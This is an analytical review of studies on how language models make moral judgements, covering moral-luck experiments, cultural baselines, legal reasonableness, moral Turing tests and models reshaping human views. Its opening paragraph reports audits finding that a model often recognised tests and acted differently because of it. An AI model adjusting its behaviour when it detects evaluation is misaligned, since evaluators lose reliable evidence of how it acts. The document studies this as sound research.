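The blog post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, Anthropic found signs inside the model that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced what it did. A short story followed by a rating scale is probably easy to recognise as a test, but human volunteers also know that they are in a study. As cheema points out, knowing how often a model recognises a test doesn't tell us how much this changes its behaviour, or in which direction. A researcher can investigate this by presenting the same conflict as an ordinary request for advice. Since a new format can alter verdicts by itself, the most informative comparison is again between the factor weights in the two formats.

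### The 2026 roadmap

*A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Haas and colleagues, Nature, 2026) sets out what a convincing test would have to show. It distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally acceptable answers, from moral competence, which is giving such answers based on morally relevant considerations. Similarly, a student who has memorised the answers to an exam performs well without being competent in the subject.

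The roadmap identifies three obstacles to testing competence. One is what Libert and colleagues describe as the facsimile problem, in which a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without having any stable commitments. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a news service at the university of Joshua May, one of the roadmap's co-authors, the proposed remedy is to write new questions that models can't have seen and that are designed to stop them from guessing the expected answer, and to repeat each question with different wording and in different formats.

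Another obstacle is that moral judgements depend on many considerations at once, which the roadmap calls moral multidimensionality. UAB Reporter gives the example of lying to one's spouse, which is usually wrong but usually fine when planning a surprise party. Whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. The roadmap recommends questions in which researchers can change many relevant and irrelevant details and check that only the relevant ones affect the answer.

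The remaining obstacle is pluralism, since moral norms vary across cultures and areas of life. The roadmap suggests that developing tests for particular cultures may require a joint global effort. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), in its summary of the roadmap, emphasises the related difficulty that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives instead of one stable standpoint.

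These proposals are sensible, and the studies above already carry out parts of them. But pluralism can conflict with consistency. A model that gives different advice to a user in Los Angeles and one on Yasawa might be adapting to local norms, or it might be inconsistent. To tell which, researchers would have to state the culture and check that the model's answers are stable within each one.

It is also unclear how much moral competence a test of answers could establish. If a model's verdicts change with every relevant detail and with no irrelevant one, including in new stories, that is strong evidence that it responds to the right considerations. Marking its written arguments could add to the evidence, although researchers dispute whether the existing criteria are fair. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that some definitions of moral competence also require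 motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models lack competence in this strong sense. A test of how a model weighs intention and outcome can't show whether the model has this kind of competence, and researchers shouldn't present it as if it could.

### Validating one test of intention and outcome

The following procedure applies these checks to a test of whether a model weighs intention and outcome as people do when they assign blame. The steps that require the least effort come early, so that a flawed test fails before much work goes into it.

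1. State the claim and what would count against it. Following Cushman, the researcher might predict that intention will affect blame more than outcome does, and that outcome will hardly affect ratings of wrongness. They should also decide in advance how close a model's factor weights must be to people's to count as a match.

2. Write 20 new settings, each with the four combinations of intention and outcome, for a total of 80 stories. For every story, add a paraphrase with the same meaning and a version with an irrelevant detail. For some, add a version in which one or two words reverse the intention, such as "hoping to burn" and "hoping not to burn".

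3. Ask a few people factual questions about what the person in each story meant to do and what happened. Rewrite any story that they misunderstand. Then ask the model the same questions in separate conversations, and analyse separately any stories that it gets wrong.

4. Run a pilot with 20 people per story and estimate the reliability. If it is 0.81, about 90 people per story would raise it to 0.95 and the ceiling to 0.97. If each person rates eight stories from different settings, that takes 900 people for the blame question and another 900 for wrongness. Further groups should rate the paraphrases and the versions with irrelevant details, because the model's instability means little without people's own.

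5. Put each story to the model many times, with different layouts and answer labels and only one story per conversation. Record how much the ratings vary when nothing changes, and count refusals separately for each combination of intention and outcome.

6. Calculate the model's factor weights for the original stories, the paraphrases and the versions with irrelevant details. They should stay about the same, or move only as much as people's do. Reversing the intention with a word or two should change the blame ratings about as much as it changes people's.

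7. Give the model Cushman's published stories as well. If its weights match people's there but not in the new settings, it has probably learned the published result or something close to it.

8. Compare the model's weights with people's, including the uncertainty in both. Then compare the spread of the answers, and only after that the overall correlation, as a share of its ceiling. It is worth asking about motives too, since Wu and Dreher found that similar judgements of character can hide different views of why someone acted.

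9. Rewrite some of the stories as requests for advice and calculate the weights again.

10. Repeat the survey in at least one society where people give intention a different weight, and limit the claim to the groups whose answers the model matched.

Suppose people's weights are 3 for intention and 1 for outcome. Suppose also that a model's weights are 3.2 and 0.9 in the new stories and almost the same after paraphrasing, but 1.5 and 2.5 when a user asks for advice. The researcher could then report that, when rating short stories, the model weighs intention and outcome much as these participants do, but could not extend that claim to advice about real accidents.

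## Is agreement with people the right standard?

A model that weighs intention and outcome as people do is similar to people in that respect. Whether that similarity is desirable depends on what the researcher wants the model for.

A psychologist who uses a model in place of human participants needs it to answer as they would, mistakes included. For this purpose, the right standard is agreement with people, in the spread of answers as well as the average. *The Generative Reasonable Person* uses models this way to repeat three published experiments, on negligence, consent and the reading of contracts, with nearly 10,000 simulated decisions. It suggests that, within proper limits, simulated people could serve as a kind of dictionary of what the public considers reasonable.

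A company may instead want to predict how users will react to a model's judgements. Agreement is useful evidence, since users will probably object less to a verdict they share. But their reaction also depends on how the model explains itself and on who they think wrote the explanation, so the company should also ask users what they think of the judgements.

It is much less clear what agreement shows about whether a judgement is *good*. Agreement counts for something, because a model that judged burning a classmate for fun acceptable would be badly mistaken, and almost anyone could point this out. But people make mistakes too. American partisans gave less weight to an excuse when the wrongdoer belonged to the other side, and hardly anyone would want a model to do the same. Outcome effects are a harder case because philosophers disagree about whether they are mistakes.

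### Does a bad outcome deserve more blame?

Philosophers speak of *moral luck* when something beyond a person's control affects how much blame that person deserves. The idea conflicts with the control principle, which holds that people are responsible only for what they can control.

*No luck for moral luck* (Kneer and Machery, 2019) tested whether people accept moral luck. In its story, a mother is about to bath her two-year-old son when the phone rings. She tells him to stand by the tub and leaves the room for five minutes. In one version he has drowned when she returns, and in the other he is still standing by the tub.

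They gave one version to each of 196 Americans and both versions to another 95. The table shows the size of the outcome effect (Cohen's d) in each group and the share of the second group who judged the two mothers identically.

| Judgement | Effect, one ending | Effect, both endings | Judged both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 | 0.06 | 96% |
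| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

A story about a toymaker who uses untested paint gave similar results. Of 320 people who read both endings, 83% blamed him equally whether or not the paint killed children, but only 55% chose the same punishment. Kneer and Machery also asked about the general principle, and 83% agreed that two people who act identically and differ only in luck are equally to blame.

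As in Kneer's later work with Skoczeń, hindsight explains much of the effect among people who read only one ending. Another 566 participants put the chance of an accident at 59% on average when the boy drowned and 47% when he was safe, though they thought the mother knew the same amount about the danger in both cases.

These results support a strong argument against copying the outcome effect. Both mothers took the same risk, and most people who see both endings judge them alike. A model that blamed the unlucky mother more would copy a judgement that most people reject on reflection.

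A reader who sees only one ending may have a good reason to revise their estimate of the risk. Suppose a reader thinks the chance of a drowning was either 1% or 10%, and considers the two equally likely, so their initial estimate is 5.5%. By the rules of probability, that estimate should rise to about 9.2% if the boy drowns and fall to about 5.3% if he is safe. Kneer and Machery acknowledge that such a revision may be rational, but reply that it doesn't yet justify calling one mother more negligent, because negligence depends on the risk as one could assess it at the time. Researchers could remove this reason to revise by stating the risk in the story.

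The argument also relies on agreement with people, but only those who have compared both cases. Their judgement seems a better guide than a first reaction. Still, even if everyone surveyed rejected moral luck, that would not show that they were right to.

Tiffany (2023), in *Inclusive Blameworthiness and the Wrongfulness of Causing Harm*, defends the view that results properly add to blame. In his example, Villanelle shoots at Eve and kills her. Oxana does exactly the same with the same intent, but a falling chandelier stops the bullet. Some philosophers hold that the two women deserve equal blame, because blame should depend only on what is internal to a person, such as intentions and values. Others say that Villanelle is to blame for *more things* than Oxana, including a death, without deserving *more blame*. Tiffany thinks Villanelle deserves more blame, and he uses a formula from Robert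 Nozick and David Brink to explain why:

blame deserved = wrongfulness of the act × responsibility for it

Responsibility runs from 0, for someone with a full excuse, to 1. Both women are fully responsible, so each scores 1. If killing has a wrongfulness of 10 and attempted killing 7, Villanelle deserves 10 units of blame and Oxana 7. The numbers are only illustrative, and Tiffany doubts that anyone could measure blame precisely. On this view, luck affects which offence Villanelle is responsible for, not how responsible she is.

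Tiffany supports this with the example of luck in opportunities. One person may commit a worse offence than another only because the other never had the chance, and we still blame the first person for what they did. He argues that if luck can affect blame by determining whether someone gets to act, it is hard to see why it can't do so by determining whether the act succeeds. A critic could reply that a person who never acts has made no attempt, while Oxana has done everything that Villanelle did.

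In Tiffany's formula, harm increases blame by increasing wrongness, whereas in Cushman's experiment, the outcome affected ratings of blame but hardly affected ratings of wrongness. This doesn't refute Tiffany, who is arguing about what people deserve, not how they judge. However, a model built to follow his view would also differ from people.

The formula also doesn't imply that a bad result makes someone's earlier conduct more careless, so it doesn't support the very large effects that the ending had on GPT-4's ratings of recklessness and negligence in 2023. A smaller effect on blame alone could be a fault or a virtue, depending on who is right about moral luck. A model might reasonably answer that the two mothers took the same risk and that people disagree about whether the unlucky one deserves more blame. A test that accepts only a number from 1 to 7 would give no credit for that answer.

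### Whose judgements form the baseline?

Even where agreement is a sensible goal, researchers have to decide whom the model should agree with. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) used a better sample of people than most studies. Kirgis gave 21 models 116 one-sentence stories that a nationally representative sample of Americans had already rated from 0 (not at all wrong) to 4 (extremely wrong). Each story describes a violation of one of six values. For example, an employee who jokes with competitors about his company's bad year violates loyalty, and a man who tells his fiancée to switch to his political party violates liberty.

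The models ranked the types of violation in roughly the same order as the American sample. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than people did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. The largest gap was for loyalty. In earlier American research, liberals gave the most weight to care and fairness, while conservatives weighted all the values more evenly, so the models' ratings leaned liberal.

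For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the American average. If agreement with that average were the standard for good judgement, these companies' models would have been getting worse. The companies may instead have been training them towards particular values. Kirgis suggests, for example, that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers deliberately encourage. His study can't show where in training the differences arose. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and he compared them with only one survey of people, published in 2015.

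A national average can also hide disagreement. If half the population rates a disloyal act 1 and the other half rates it 3, a model that rates it 1 is one point from the average but agrees with half the population. Researchers should therefore report how far a model's ratings are from those of each main group as well as from the average.

People in Yasawa judged deliberate and accidental acts almost alike, so a sample that represents the United States doesn't represent them. Kirgis asks whether models should match a baseline that changes with the user's politics and culture. Such a baseline would suit a simulation, where the researcher wants to know what a particular group thinks. It is less attractive for advice, because a model that adopted each user's values would seldom tell users they were wrong.

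### Reasonableness in law

In some areas of law, ordinary people's judgement partly determines what the law requires. A shop must take reasonable care to clean up spills, for example, but no statute sets a time limit. Lawyers call this kind of requirement a *standard*, as opposed to a *rule* such as a speed limit, and juries of ordinary people often apply it.

Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 500 Americans and 26 models to answer 25 such questions with a number. About half the people said what amount would be reasonable, and the rest said what amount would be ideal. Each model gave the amount that would be reasonable 20 times per question. The table shows the median answers to some of the questions on which models and people differed.

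| Question | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a traffic stop | 12 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Wait for a criminal trial | 6 weeks | 12 weeks |
| Detention of an immigrant before removal | 10 days | 90 days |
| Share of a car maker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Chance that a company liable for pollution will pollute again | 50% | 30% |
| Ban on working for a former employer's competitors | 6 months | 12 months |

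Patel and colleagues conclude that the models broadly track human judgement. That seems fair for most of the 25 questions. The distribution of the models' answers was detectably different from that of people's on 23 of them, but the difference was large on only four. The researchers also say that no typical answer from the models was wildly different from people's, which is hard to accept when the models would detain an immigrant nine times as long as people would.

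They also suggest that the models favour governments and companies. The answers in the table fit that description, but the researchers did not design the questions to test for it. The immigration answers have a simpler explanation. US federal law generally allows the government 90 days to remove someone after a final removal order, so the models may have treated a standard as a rule, recalling the legal limit instead of judging what was reasonable. They may have done the same when nearly all of them said that a landlord should give 24 hours' notice before entering a home, which is the legal minimum in several states.

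The models' answers varied less than people's on many questions. This would matter if courts used models to simulate jurors, as some legal scholars have discussed. If twelve copies of a model all gave "24 hours" as reasonable notice, they would have nothing to deliberate about, unlike jurors who start with different ideas of what is reasonable.

Across all the questions, the models' answers were slightly closer to those of men, white people, people over 45 and graduates than to those of other groups (Cohen's d between 0.10 and 0.25). These differences were statistically significant, but the researchers calculated them from thousands of simulated comparisons, and with enough comparisons almost any difference becomes significant. The human groups differed reliably from each other on only three of the 25 questions.

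Even here, a popular answer isn't automatically correct. If most shops left spills on the floor for an hour, an hour would be normal but not necessarily reasonable. Patel and colleagues describe earlier work by Kevin Tobia, who found that the amount people consider reasonable tends to lie between what they think is average and ideal. People's judgements of what is reasonable thus include some view of how things should be, and a model that matched only typical behaviour would miss it.

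### Do people prefer models' moral explanations?

A computer passes a Turing test if judges can't tell its answers from a person's. In 2000, Colin Allen and colleagues proposed a moral version, with questions about right and wrong. A computer could fail this version by giving noticeably better answers than a person, so they also proposed a comparative version, which the computer passes if judges rate its answers as at least as moral as the person's.

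In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) ran both versions with GPT-4. They showed 286 Americans ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act, such as robbing someone at gunpoint for drug money, was or wasn't wrong. A student had written one passage in each pair and GPT-4 the other. Without knowing this, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness.

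The researchers then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair. According to the British Psychological Society, about 80% of participants identified the computer's passage more than half the time. GPT-4 therefore passed the comparative test but failed the original one, possibly because its answers seemed too good. The researchers chose the students' best answers, but the students were taking an introductory philosophy course, so GPT-4 was not compared with experts.

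Later studies compared models with a professional, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the *New York Times* column "The Ethicist". In 2025, Dillion and colleagues reported that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly above his. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* (2026) describes a similar experiment at the Wharton business school, in which participants preferred ChatGPT's advice to Appiah's 59.6% of the time. Appiah attributed the result to the model's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average" in its training.

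In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) examined how readers' agreement with an answer relates to whether they believe a person or a model wrote it. They collected answers to 60 scenarios from people and from two GPT-3.5 models, then had 230 other people judge them. Participants identified the source correctly 64% of the time when judging answers from people and the older model, and 71% of the time when judging answers from people and the newer model. They found the source harder to identify when the researchers had a model shorten the older model's answers and add typing errors.

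Participants agreed with the models' answers more than with people's in the most emotionally difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a bridge to save five others. They agreed more with people's answers in scenarios with no moral content. Overall, they were less likely to agree with an answer if they thought a model had written it, regardless of who had actually written it.

Garcia and colleagues interpret this as a bias against AI. But they didn't vary what participants believed about the source, so participants could instead have attributed arguments to a machine because they disliked them. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same text and randomly assigning whether they are told a person or a model wrote it.

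Readers' preference for the models in difficult dilemmas is also hard to interpret, because Garcia and colleagues combined agreement with the verdict and agreement with the reasons into one measure. In these dilemmas, the newer model endorsed sacrificing someone less often than people did, and readers tended to reject arguments about how many lives an act would save, so they may have liked the model's verdicts more than its reasoning. Both models are several generations old, so the detection rates are weak evidence about current ones.

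#### Preferred or right?

Readers can prefer an explanation for reasons unrelated to whether it is correct, such as being clearer than the alternative or repeating what they already think. Advice that follows Appiah's "cultural average" would please most people because it is close to what they already believe. An adviser in a society that tolerated slavery could have earned high ratings by defending it.

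People's preference for a chat model's moral explanations is especially weak evidence that the explanations are right, because developers train these models on people's ratings. A high rating shows that this training worked, at least for readers like the raters. If the raters shared a mistake, the training may have taught it to the model, and new readers who make the same mistake would approve of the result. For example, if it is an error to blame an unlucky mother more than a lucky one who acted the same way, readers who make that error may prefer an explanation that makes it too.

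Ratings show whether people are likely to follow advice. Bad advice is more dangerous when it is well written, because people are more likely to follow it. Aharoni and colleagues warn that people may uncritically accept harmful moral guidance from models whose answers seem better than a person's. To find out whether advice is good, researchers need other evidence, such as whether the advice gets the facts right and addresses the best objections, and whether readers still accept it after hearing those objections.

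### When models change what people think

People's moral views can also move towards a model's. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two versions of GPT-4o. One argued from moral rules, such as never sacrificing an innocent person, and the other argued for whatever produced the most well-being overall. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone again.

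The researchers measured each person's leaning towards rules and towards consequences separately, with a method called process dissociation. In its standard form, half the dilemmas involve a harm that would do more good than bad, and the other half a harm that would not. Someone who cares about consequences should reject the harm more often in the second half:

leaning towards consequences (U) = share of non-beneficial harms rejected − share of beneficial harms rejected

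leaning towards rules (D) = share of beneficial harms rejected / (1 − U)

For example, a person who rejects 90% of the non-beneficial harms and 50% of the beneficial ones has a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.5 / 0.6, or about 0.83. A single score would not distinguish a person who cared more about rules from one who cared less about consequences.

The groups started with similar leanings. After the conversations, people who had talked to the rule-based version leaned more towards rules, and people who had talked to the other version leaned more towards consequences. In each group, the leaning that the model had not promoted stayed about the same, so practice with the dilemmas probably doesn't explain the changes. The table shows the difference between the groups as Cohen's d.

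| Leaning | Just after the conversations | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Towards rules | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Towards consequences | 0.98 | 0.73 |

In a second experiment, the shifts carried over to people's opinions of social and political policies.

Lyu and colleagues take the lasting effect as evidence that people had internalised the arguments. That may be too strong, because participants judged the same 20 dilemmas each time and could have remembered the conclusions they reached with the model. New dilemmas would be a better test of whether they had internalised the arguments. The models in the study also argued consistently for one principle, which ordinary chatbots don't necessarily do. But far more people use ordinary chatbots, and some of these share a slant, such as the preference for inaction that Cheung and colleagues found.

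This kind of influence makes agreement harder to interpret. Suppose a bad outcome adds one point to people's ratings of blame and nothing to a model's. If years of advice from the model reduced that effect to half a point in people, the gap would halve even though the model had not changed. Researchers can watch for this by keeping dated human answers to the same stories and recording how often new participants ask chatbots for advice.

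A shift towards the model's view isn't necessarily harmful, since people also change their minds after hearing a good argument. If chatbots persuaded most people that an unlucky mother deserves no extra blame, the human baseline would move closer to Kneer and Machery's position and further from Tiffany's. Agreement with the models would rise whether people had corrected a mistake or made a new one.
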